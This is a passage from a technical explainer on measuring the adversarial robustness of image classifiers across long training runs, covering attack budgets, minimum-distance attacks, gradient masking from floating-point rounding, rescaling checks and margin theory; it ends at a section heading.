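Attacking nine target classes takes a lot of time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, timed untargeted and targeted APGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The untargeted attack with cross-entropy took 272 seconds and left 70.28% of the images correctly classified. The attack with nine targets took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29%. Their own untargeted version, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, left 67.44% in 275 seconds, which makes it a good choice for someone with 20 checkpoints to test.

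Even a strong standard attack may need changes for a particular network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences, which generally involved designing a loss on which gradient descent could succeed, choosing a way to minimise it, and revising both after each failed attempt. If an experimenter designs a new attack because a high score at epoch 2,000 looks suspicious, running it only on that checkpoint would break the rule of equal effort. The experimenter can keep the effort equal by running the new attack on all the other checkpoints too, and counting the network as fooled on an image if either the old or the new attack succeeds.

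### Small budgets and minimum distances

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean data may have close to zero accuracy at every checkpoint. This floor effect would hide any change in the network's robustness to smaller perturbations.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Three of them scored 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so a leaderboard at this budget would rank them equal. Scionis and colleagues also plotted each network's robust accuracy against the budget and measured the area under the curve. They expressed this area as a percentage of the area for an imaginary network that did as well on each image as the best of the 20. The three networks scored 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5%. Three checkpoints of a single run could likewise all score 0% at one budget but differ in the area under the curve.

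To avoid the floor, the experimenter can test a series of budgets, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. Budgets below one level help measure how far each image lies from an error, even though an attacker who has to save the result as an 8-bit image could not use them. Testing several budgets also keeps the result from depending on a single one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget in the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Similarly, a later checkpoint could be more robust than an earlier one to tiny changes but less robust to larger ones.

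Running PGD separately at every budget wastes computation. A minimum-distance attack estimates the minimum adversarial distance of each image, and sorting these distances gives the whole curve. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive while the network gives the right answer. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between keeping the change small and fooling the network. The attack is slow because it tries many weights for each image.

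DeepFool is much faster. It treats the network as linear around the current image, where it can calculate the distance to an error directly. Write $z_y$ for the logit of the true class and $z_k$ for that of another class. The estimated distance to the boundary between them is

$$\frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|_q},$$

where $q$ depends on the attacker's norm, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, $q$ is 1, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient values. In the linear classifier with four weights of 1, the same formula gave 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. DeepFool moves to the nearest estimated boundary, recalculates the gradients there and repeats until the network makes a mistake. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), its main weakness is that nothing pulls it back towards the original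 image, so it often returns a larger change than necessary.

FAB, the attack in that paper, adds such a pull. At each step, it finds the points on the estimated boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of those two points. Whenever the network misclassifies the current image, FAB records the distance, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues the search. Newer methods adapt PGD for the same purpose. Scionis and colleagues built a version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after a success and expands it after a failure.

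The median distance is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. It summarises the curve and, unlike the average, is not sensitive to a few very resistant images. Both measures depend on ordinary accuracy. If further training corrects some images that the network misclassified without any attack, the median can rise even though no other image's distance has changed. An experimenter can remove this effect by also reporting the median for only the images that every checkpoint classifies correctly.

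Plotting a curve also helps detect some faulty attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending it until the attack always succeeds, and checking that a larger budget never lowers the success rate. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so accuracy above random guessing means the attack is broken. They also recommend checking that attacks with many steps do better than those with one, and that gradient-free attacks rarely succeed on images where gradient-based ones fail.

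Minimum-distance attacks can still miss adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues (2026) found that their largest combination of such attacks was nearly as strong as AutoAttack at its usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets, giving robust accuracies only 0.2 points higher on average over 13 networks. But these networks were built for robustness, and every attack in the combination uses gradients. For a clean-trained network after thousands of epochs, it would be sensible to add Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, at a few of the budgets.

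### Source and target checkpoints

Testing every checkpoint on every set of examples gives a table with a row for each source and a column for each target. Each cell gives the target's accuracy. The table below uses invented figures for three checkpoints, 1,000 images and a budget of 1/255.

| Examples built against | Tested on epoch 20 | Tested on epoch 200 | Tested on epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
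| Epoch 20 | **12%** | 41% | 63% |
| Epoch 200 | 35% | **11%** | 38% |
| Epoch 2,000 | 48% | 33% | **19%** |
| Correct on the examples from all three sources | 11% | 10% | 12% |

The bold diagonal shows robust accuracy, measured with regenerated attacks. The other cells measure transfer. An experimenter who built a fixed set of attacks at epoch 20 would see only the top row, where accuracy rises from 12% to 63%, while accuracy along the diagonal rises from 12% to 19%.

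Even the smaller rise is false. At epoch 2,000, 190 images survived the attack built against that checkpoint, but the adversarial examples from epochs 20 and 200 fooled the network on 70 of them, leaving 120. The attack at epoch 2,000 was therefore too weak, and the checkpoint's true robust accuracy is at most 12%.

The experimenter should report the bottom row, which takes the worst result for each image across all sources. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same when several attacks are run on a defence. The experimenter should test every checkpoint on examples from later checkpoints as well as earlier ones. Otherwise the first checkpoint would be tested on one set and the twentieth on twenty, which would make robustness appear to decline. If old examples often succeed where the new attack fails, the attack needs improving at every checkpoint. One improvement that takes little extra compute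 is to begin one of the attack's restarts from the most damaging old example, while still measuring the perturbation budget from the original image.

Zhang and colleagues found a network on which transferred examples worked much better than a direct attack. The network, designed as a defence, is given noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under 500 steps of PGD. They replaced the rule for combining predictions with a simple average, built examples against this altered network and tested them on the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, and further improvements to the attack lowered it to 11.3%. The combining rule had been giving the attack misleading gradients. An ordinary classifier has no such rule, but its gradients can become unhelpful for other reasons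 after long training, and examples from earlier checkpoints may then expose the problem.

### The cost

Suppose an experimenter attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 100 steps of PGD and 5 restarts, at each of 20 checkpoints. This requires

$$10{,}000 \times 100 \times 5 \times 20 = 100{,}000{,}000$$

gradient evaluations. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 2,000 epochs of training also process 100 million examples, each of which needs a gradient. Testing the run therefore takes roughly as much computation as the training did.

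Using 1,000 images reduces the number to 10 million, the equivalent of 200 epochs. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images for each network, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* used a similar number to run AutoAttack at several budgets. For a robust accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 1 percentage point to about 3. Comparisons between checkpoints lose less precision because the images are the same each time. Filling in the rest of the source-target table adds little computation. With 20 checkpoints, it takes 380 extra classifications per image, or 380,000 in all, and none of them requires a gradient.

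A curve over six budgets takes six times as much computation with PGD as a single budget, and this is where minimum-distance attacks save the most. Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. By Croce and Hein's formula, each FAB step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. So 100 steps of FAB take about 300 passes per image and cover every budget, while 100 steps of PGD at each of six budgets take 1,200.

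The compute AutoAttack needs depends on the network, because it runs several attacks in sequence and drops an image once one of them succeeds. In the $\ell_\infty$ tests of Scionis and colleagues, it used 192 passes per image on a network with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. On a clean-trained network with almost no robustness, AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budget therefore needs less compute than five PGD restarts run to completion. It needs a lot of compute at small perturbation budgets, where more images survive, or if a later checkpoint is robust.

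Scionis and colleagues also suggest first attacking a new network with a combination that takes little compute. If its curve already lies below that of a reference network tested at full strength, they reject the new network, because more effort could only lower its curve. With checkpoints, this could give an early indication that robustness has declined, assuming that the full attack on the earlier checkpoint came close to its true curve. It can't establish an improvement, so if the later checkpoint's curve is higher, the experimenter still has to attack it at full strength.

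## Can long training make a regenerated attack fail?

Long training can make a regenerated attack fail because it may flatten the loss that PGD climbs so much that floating-point arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients give an attack no direction or a wrong one. Running the same attack with the same settings at every checkpoint does not prevent gradient masking.

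### Why the logits keep growing

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can lower the loss without changing any prediction, by scaling up all the logits by the same factor. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4 and the nine other classes have logits of 0. The loss is then 0.15, and doubling every logit reduces it to 0.003.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). In a simple network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With three layers, making the weights 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger. When Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the weight updates soon lined up with the direction that scales up the weights once training accuracy reached 100%. In the output layers,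 the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction rose to as much as 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

Scaling the logits raises all margins in proportion. If the hardest training image has a margin of 2 and an easy one has a margin of 20, multiplying the logits by five raises the margins to 10 and 100. The hardest image still contributes a little to the loss, so training can continue to reduce it, but the easy image's margin is already far beyond what floating-point arithmetic can handle.

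Weight decay limits this growth in margins. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic with AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Margins levelled off at about 18 with strong weight decay and a loss corrected for rounding, but kept rising without weight decay. They add that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The risk is probably greatest in long runs on small or easy datasets with little weight decay.

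### Two rounding thresholds

For an image with true class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

The first term lowers the true class's logit, and the second raises the other logits. Both shrink roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the logit margin. (The exact formula compares the true logit with a smooth maximum of the others, which for ten classes exceeds the highest one by at most 2.2.) At a margin of 5, $e^{-m}$ is about 0.007, and at 50 it is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. In exact arithmetic, this shrinkage would not affect PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which uses only the gradient's sign.

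Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. To compute the softmax, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, so the sum of exponentials becomes $1 + e^{-m}$. Above a margin of about 16.6, this sum rounds to exactly 1. The probability $p_y$ is then 1, and both the loss and the first term of the gradient are 0.

The second term stays nonzero. The software computes each wrong class's probability by dividing a tiny number by 1, and a 32-bit number can be extremely small without being rounded to zero, as long as it isn't added to a much larger number such as 1. PGD takes the sign of the remaining gradient and moves each pixel by the usual amount.

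The surviving term may move some pixels the wrong way. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the wrong class's logit by 1 and the true class's logit by 3. The attacker should darken the pixel, but following the surviving term would brighten it. This problem doesn't arise if the network has two classes and their logits are exact opposites, because both terms then point the same way.

The second threshold is at a margin of about 87 to 103. The smallest 32-bit number with full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, or $e^{-87}$. The format also has less precise numbers down to $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, or $e^{-103}$, but some software and hardware round these to zero. Once the probability of every wrong class is zero, the gradient and its sign are zero too, so PGD leaves the image where it started. A random start helps only if it lands where the margin is smaller.

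| Number format | Margin at which the loss and the true-class term round to zero | Margin at which the other terms round to zero |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 87 to 92 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87 to 103 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708 to 744 |

Some attacks fail once the margin passes the first threshold. If a two-class network has a single output and the software computes its gradient as $p_y - 1$, the gradient rounds to zero when the margin exceeds 16.6. Auto-PGD can also fail, because it compares losses to decide which point is best. If the loss rounds to zero at every point it checks, no step counts as an improvement, so the attack halves its step size and returns to the starting point. Attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget divide the gradient by its length, and programmers often add a small constant to that length to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is $10^{-12}$, the steps become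 much too short once the margin is well above 28.

### The same rounding during training

Prieto and colleagues found the first threshold while studying grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. They call the rounding Softmax Collapse. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the training examples affected at each epoch. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, and the collapse began earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. When they deliberately set the true-class gradient to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks generalized without weight decay.

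So an extra thousand epochs may involve very little learning. Prieto and colleagues point out that rounding can also stop the growth in normalized margin that theory predicts for long training. An experimenter who finds no late gain in robustness should therefore check whether training had stalled.

Training can also become unstable at the threshold. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues trace the periodic loss spikes of long unregularized training to the limited precision of the cross-entropy calculation. Barron and colleagues explain how a spike can develop with Adam-type optimizers. While all the images in a batch are above the threshold, the optimizer's running record of gradient sizes decays towards zero. When a few images drop back below it, their gradients return, and the optimizer takes a huge step because it divides them by a tiny value. In one run without weight decay,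 a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. A checkpoint saved just after such a spike may not be representative of the training before or after it.

### Ballot classifiers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found zero gradients in networks that had only ordinary training. The networks classified bubbles on ballots as blank or filled. This task is easy, and the networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy on clearly blank or filled bubbles. The researchers believe this is the first report of gradient masking in classifiers without any defence.

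They ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each network classified correctly. For networks trained only on clear examples, the number of images with a gradient of exactly zero at the first step was as follows.

| Network | Filled bubbles (of 500) | Blank bubbles (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, three convolutional layers | 500 | 0 |
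| ResNet-20 | 500 | 500 |

The results fit the two thresholds. SimpleCNN gave the wrong class an average probability of about $10^{-21}$ on blank bubbles, which corresponds to a margin of about 48. This margin is far above the first threshold but below the second, and none of these images had a zero gradient. Mahmood and colleagues also worked through two similar-looking borderline marks by hand. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. The other had a margin of 36.6 and a nonzero gradient.

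They then attacked the networks with Auto-PGD, once using cross-entropy and once using an adaptation of the DLR loss based on the difference between the two logits. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the networks. "Clear" training sets contained only clearly blank or filled bubbles, while "borderline" ones also contained ambiguous marks. Twins is a vision transformer, a different type of network.

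| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, borderline | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
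| SimpleCNN, borderline | cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, borderline | logit difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins, borderline | cross-entropy | 24.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins, borderline | logit difference | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace a filled bubble with a blank one, so no classifier can have any true robustness. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles still scored 100% under cross-entropy. The cross-entropy score of the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget.

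The number of zero gradients can be used to tell whether a test is faulty, but not how far off its result is, because a network can have zero gradients without being fragile. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had zero gradients on all 1,000 images, yet it also withstood the logit-difference attack at 8/255 on every image. The ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks had zero gradients at the first step on only 179 images, yet the logit-difference attack lowered its score from 30.4% to zero.

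Mahmood and colleagues tested finished networks, so their results don't show when the gradients vanished during training. Their task was also much easier than CIFAR-10, where margins may grow more slowly. An experimenter can check this by recording the median margin at each checkpoint, the share of images with a loss of exactly zero, and the share with a gradient of exactly zero.

### The rescaling test

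An experimenter can test whether large logits are weakening an attack by dividing all the logits by a positive constant $\alpha$ before the softmax and running the attack again. The division doesn't change which logit is highest for any input, so the network has the same adversarial examples, minimum distances and true robust accuracy as before. If the measured robust accuracy changes by more than the random variation between runs, the attack must have missed some adversarial examples in at least one of the two tests.

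For the ballot mark with a margin of 97.8, dividing the logits by 10 reduces the margin to 9.8. This raises the factor $e^{-m}$ from about $3 \times 10^{-43}$ to $6 \times 10^{-5}$, which is easily large enough for 32-bit arithmetic.

Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 network using 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

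A study of long training should use the same list of divisors at every checkpoint and count an image as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly when attacked with each divisor. Suppose accuracy under PGD is 12% at epoch 20 and 45% at epoch 2,000, but with the additional divisors it is 12% and 13%. Then 32 of the 33 points gained came from the attack failing.

Too large a divisor can weaken the attack. As $\alpha$ grows, the softmax probabilities become nearly equal, and the attack raises the average of all the wrong logits instead of concentrating on the largest one, so the score may rise again. Since each score is an upper bound, the lowest is the most accurate.

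The experimenter can also run the test in reverse by scaling up the early checkpoint's logits until its median margin matches the late checkpoint's. If this raises the early checkpoint's score under the ordinary attack by about as much as long training appeared to, larger logits alone could explain the apparent gain.

### Better losses and more precise arithmetic

The simplest way to avoid the softmax problem is to attack the logits directly. The logit-difference loss, which comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, is

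$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Its gradient contains no exponentials, so it doesn't shrink as the margin grows. Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling of the logits could in principle still cause trouble, and their Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, removes the scale altogether:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

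Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 60 and the next two have 10 and 5, the DLR loss is −50/55, or about −0.91. Dividing all three logits by 10 doesn't change the loss. The formula uses a third logit, so it doesn't work for two classes. Mahmood and colleagues therefore dropped the denominator, which leaves the logit-difference loss.

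Croce and Hein attacked 43 robust networks with Auto-PGD. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the logit difference, and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the logit difference than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

Cross-entropy is still useful at the start of an attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also tried their attack, which switches from cross-entropy to DLR, in the opposite order. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this left 69.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 67.7% for the basic version in the original order. But on a clean-trained network with very large logits, the cross-entropy phase may achieve nothing, so the attack would depend entirely on the DLR phase.

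Using 64-bit arithmetic raises both thresholds but doesn't remove them. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit arithmetic on their ballot networks. In Barron and colleagues' experiments, even 64-bit training had problems when the optimizer settings allowed margins to approach 36.7. Converting only the logits and the loss to 64 bits restores the true-class term for margins above 16.6. It doesn't help above the second threshold, because the gradient rounds to zero again when it passes back into a 32-bit network. For margins that large, the experimenter has to run the whole network in 64 bits or divide the logits.

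Barron and colleagues also rewrote the cross-entropy calculation so that the software never adds $e^{-m}$ to 1 before taking the logarithm. It computes the true-class term as the negative sum of the other terms. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard software returns a loss of zero, while their version returns the correct small value. This removes the first threshold in 32-bit arithmetic but not the second, so a PGD attack on a network with margins above 100 would still fail.

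Attacking with a very large budget is another useful check, but it is easier to pass than the rescaling test. An attack can succeed completely at large budgets and still greatly overestimate robustness at a small one. Under the cross-entropy attack, twins had 0% accuracy at every budget from 8/255 upwards. At 4/255, they had 24.3% accuracy under that attack but 1.1% under the logit-difference attack.

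### Masking at particular epochs

Gradients that are far from zero can also point an attack in the wrong direction. Rescaling the logits may not help then, and a gradient-free attack is a better check. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, describe gradient masking that appears suddenly during training. TRADES is adversarial rather than clean training, because it penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Their finding still shows how much a robustness score can depend on the choice of checkpoint.

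They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the same settings and different random seeds.

| Run | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scored higher than the regular one under PGD, although its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only about half as high. It scored much lower under Square Attack than under PGD, which is strong evidence of masking because Square Attack doesn't use gradients and normally finds fewer adversarial examples than PGD. Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable if the gap between these two scores was at least 8 points. With these settings, 7 of 10 runs were unstable, compared with none of 10 when they doubled the batch size, the number of images in each weight update.

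In one unstable run, the trouble began at epoch 102. Li and colleagues followed it with a measure called the first-order stationary condition, which estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it kept its current slope. For an attack that has reached the image $x^k$, it is

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ (x + \delta - x^k)^\top \nabla_x L(x^k).$$

A value near zero normally means that the attack has converged. At epoch 102 the value rose sharply, while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly. In some runs it later fell back to nearly zero without any intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. A study that saved a checkpoint during such an episode could report a gain in robustness that was absent before and after the episode.

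This measure would miss the rounding problem because it is also zero when the gradient is exactly zero, so an attack that had never moved would seem to have converged perfectly. Researchers should therefore also record the loss and the gradient, and run Square Attack, which is gradient-free, at every checkpoint where the score jumps. If Square Attack compares candidate images by their cross-entropy loss, the first threshold can affect it too, so it should compare logits instead.

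Two other tests exposed the masking in "Ensemble everything everywhere", the defence that uses several resolutions and a misleading rule for combining predictions. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and the other a random direction perpendicular to it. The surface was full of spikes, on which gradient ascent easily gets stuck. When they switched off the random noise that the defence adds to its input, the surface became much smoother, though an obstacle remained.

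In the second test, the experimenter replaces the network's final layer and retrains it so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the attack. An attack that fails on some of these images is too weak. The attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of them. Stronger attacks later reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to 13.6%.

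After long clean training, much of the growth in a network's logits may come from the final layer, and the second test removes that growth by replacing the layer. An attack could then succeed on the retrained network but fail on the original, so the experimenter should scale the new layer's logits to match the old margins.

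## Does theory predict that longer training helps?

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive constant changes none of its adversarial examples, so the growth in logits during long training can't make it more robust. Any real gain must come from a change in the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that long training turns the weights towards a larger margin for their size, and suggested that this might improve robustness. Later theorems that start from the same result show that, in some settings, training produces networks that are much easier to fool than they need to be.

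### The normalized margin

The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional networks with $L$ layers have this property if they use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and have no biases (constants added to a layer's weighted sums) after the first layer.

The normalized margin is the smallest logit margin on the training set, divided by the same power of the weight norm:

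$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n q_n(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

Here $q_n$ is the logit margin on training image $n$. Doubling all the weights multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $2^L$, so only a change in the direction of the weights can affect the ratio.

Lyu and Li also assume that the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does, and that at some point in training it becomes low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training image correctly. They analyse ReLU networks under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their result for ordinary gradient descent requires the network's output to vary smoothly with its weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Their analysis doesn't include weight decay.

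Under these assumptions, the normalized margin may dip briefly, but a smoothed version of it never falls once the network has fitted the data. For the exponential loss $\mathcal{L} = \sum_n e^{-q_n}$, the smoothed version is

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L}(\theta))}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

The images with the smallest margins contribute most of the loss, so $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$ is close to the smallest margin. The two differ by at most $\log N$ for $N$ training images. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, that is about 11, which is nearly half of a margin of 23 but only 0.5% of a margin of 2,030. Lyu and Li proved that the weights grow without limit, so the two versions of the normalized margin eventually agree.

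To show that the smoothed margin rises, they split the movement of the weights into growth in length and change of direction. Writing $\hat\theta$ for the weights scaled to norm 1, they obtained

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; L\left(\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|_2\right)^{-1}\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\right\|_2^2.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is positive whenever the direction of the weights is changing. So once the network has fitted the data, any change in that direction increases the smoothed margin.

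The process is slow because, at a constant learning rate, $\|\theta\|_2^L$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 epochs therefore adds about as much to the logits as going from 100 to 1,000. Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01. It fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, but its normalized margin was only about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ after 10,000. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the normalized margin reached about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ in the same number of epochs. The normalized margin also rose in a larger network on CIFAR-10, and in networks with biases in every layer, which the theorem does not cover.

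They also characterized where the direction of the weights ends up. Any limit of the direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_n(\theta) \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

Solving this problem would give the largest possible normalized margin. Any solution must satisfy the KKT conditions, but in deep networks other points can satisfy them too, so training may end at a point with a smaller margin.

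### From the margin to a distance

A Lipschitz constant connects the margin, which is a difference between scores, to robustness, which concerns a distance between images. Let $\hat q(x)$ be the logit margin on image $x$ after scaling the weights to norm 1. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest $\beta$ such that changing the image by any distance $r$ never changes the margin by more than $\beta r$, so $\beta$ is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere.

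If $x'$ is a misclassified version of $x$, then $\hat q(x') \le 0$. The margin must therefore fall by at least $\hat q(x)$ on the way from $x$ to $x'$, which gives

$$\hat q(x) \le \hat q(x) - \hat q(x') \le \beta\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This holds for every misclassified $x'$, including the nearest, so the minimum adversarial distance satisfies

$$d(x) \ge \frac{\hat q(x)}{\beta}.$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, the slope is 1 once the weights have norm 1, and the bound is exact. Earlier researchers proved that gradient descent on separable data moves a linear classifier towards the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. In this case, theory does predict that long training increases the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

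In a deep network, $\beta$ changes with the weights. Suppose training doubles an image's normalized margin from 0.001 to 0.002 but also raises $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.04. The guaranteed distance then falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The true distance could still have risen, because the guaranteed distance is only a minimum, but the larger margin is no reason to expect that.

For a fully connected ReLU network with a single output, $\beta$ can't exceed 1 when the weights have norm 1, because each layer magnifies a change by at most the norm of its weights. This guarantees that no change smaller than the normalized margin can fool the network, and raising the margin strengthens this guarantee. But the guarantee can be so small that it has little practical value. If the normalized margin is 0.001, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.001, even if the nearest adversarial example is hundreds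 of times further away.

### Five checkpoints on MNIST

Lyu and Li tested robustness directly on five checkpoints of their MNIST network, which had no biases after the first layer and was trained with the rising learning rate. The table adds the logit margin implied by each checkpoint's training loss, which is roughly the margin of the hardest training images.

| Epoch | Training loss | Implied logit margin | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
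|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10.04}$ | 23 | $5.65 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15.12}$ | 35 | $9.50 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20.07}$ | 46 | $1.30 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120.01}$ | 276 | $4.61 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-881.51}$ | 2,030 | $1.18 \times 10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

They ran Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack separately against each checkpoint and plotted robust accuracy against the $\ell_2$ budget. On training images, robust accuracy rose with each checkpoint at budgets below about 0.3. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.3 could alter a single pixel by 30% of the full brightness range. Above 0.3, robust accuracy also rose over the first four checkpoints, but at some budgets the last checkpoint was little or no better than those from epochs 75 to 935.

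On test images, the five curves were almost indistinguishable at budgets below about 0.2. Above 0.2, robust accuracy again rose over the first four checkpoints, and the last checkpoint was clearly better than the first. Robust accuracy rose even though test accuracy fell slightly and Lyu and Li gave every misclassified test image a distance of zero.

Ordinary PGD would have made the final network seem almost perfectly robust, because it uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. At the last two checkpoints, 32-bit arithmetic would have rounded that whole gradient to zero on typical images, and even 64-bit arithmetic would have done so at a margin of 2,030. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this problem because it uses logit differences.

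Large logits could still have affected the attack in another way. The implied margin is 88 times larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. If the attack doesn't reduce the weight on its logit penalty enough to compensate, it returns larger changes to the input than necessary, which makes the later network look more robust. Lyu and Li varied the attack's learning rate and the number of steps in its search for the right weight, among other settings, and the curves kept their shapes and relative positions. This makes the error less likely, though dividing the logits by a constant would have been a more direct test.

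The normalized margin rose about 21-fold over the run, but robustness did not rise in proportion. Between epochs 935 and 10,000, the normalized margin rose 2.6-fold, while robust accuracy hardly changed at some budgets. If an image's normalized margin rises 2.6-fold and its distance from an error stays the same, the margin's average slope between the image and the error must also rise 2.6-fold. Lyu and Li suggest that a changing local Lipschitz constant may explain the difference, and propose combining long training with methods that limit this constant.

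Ordinary training for 10,000 epochs would probably bring a much smaller gain than the accelerated run. At a constant learning rate, the network's normalized margin after 10,000 epochs was only a little higher than the accelerated run's at epoch 107. Lyu and Li also had to compute each loss relative to the previous epoch's loss, so that rounding would not stop training early.

The experiment is good evidence that longer training can improve robustness on an easy task. It covers one small network on one dataset, and the theorem alone would not have predicted the improvement on test images.

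### Training that leads to fragile networks

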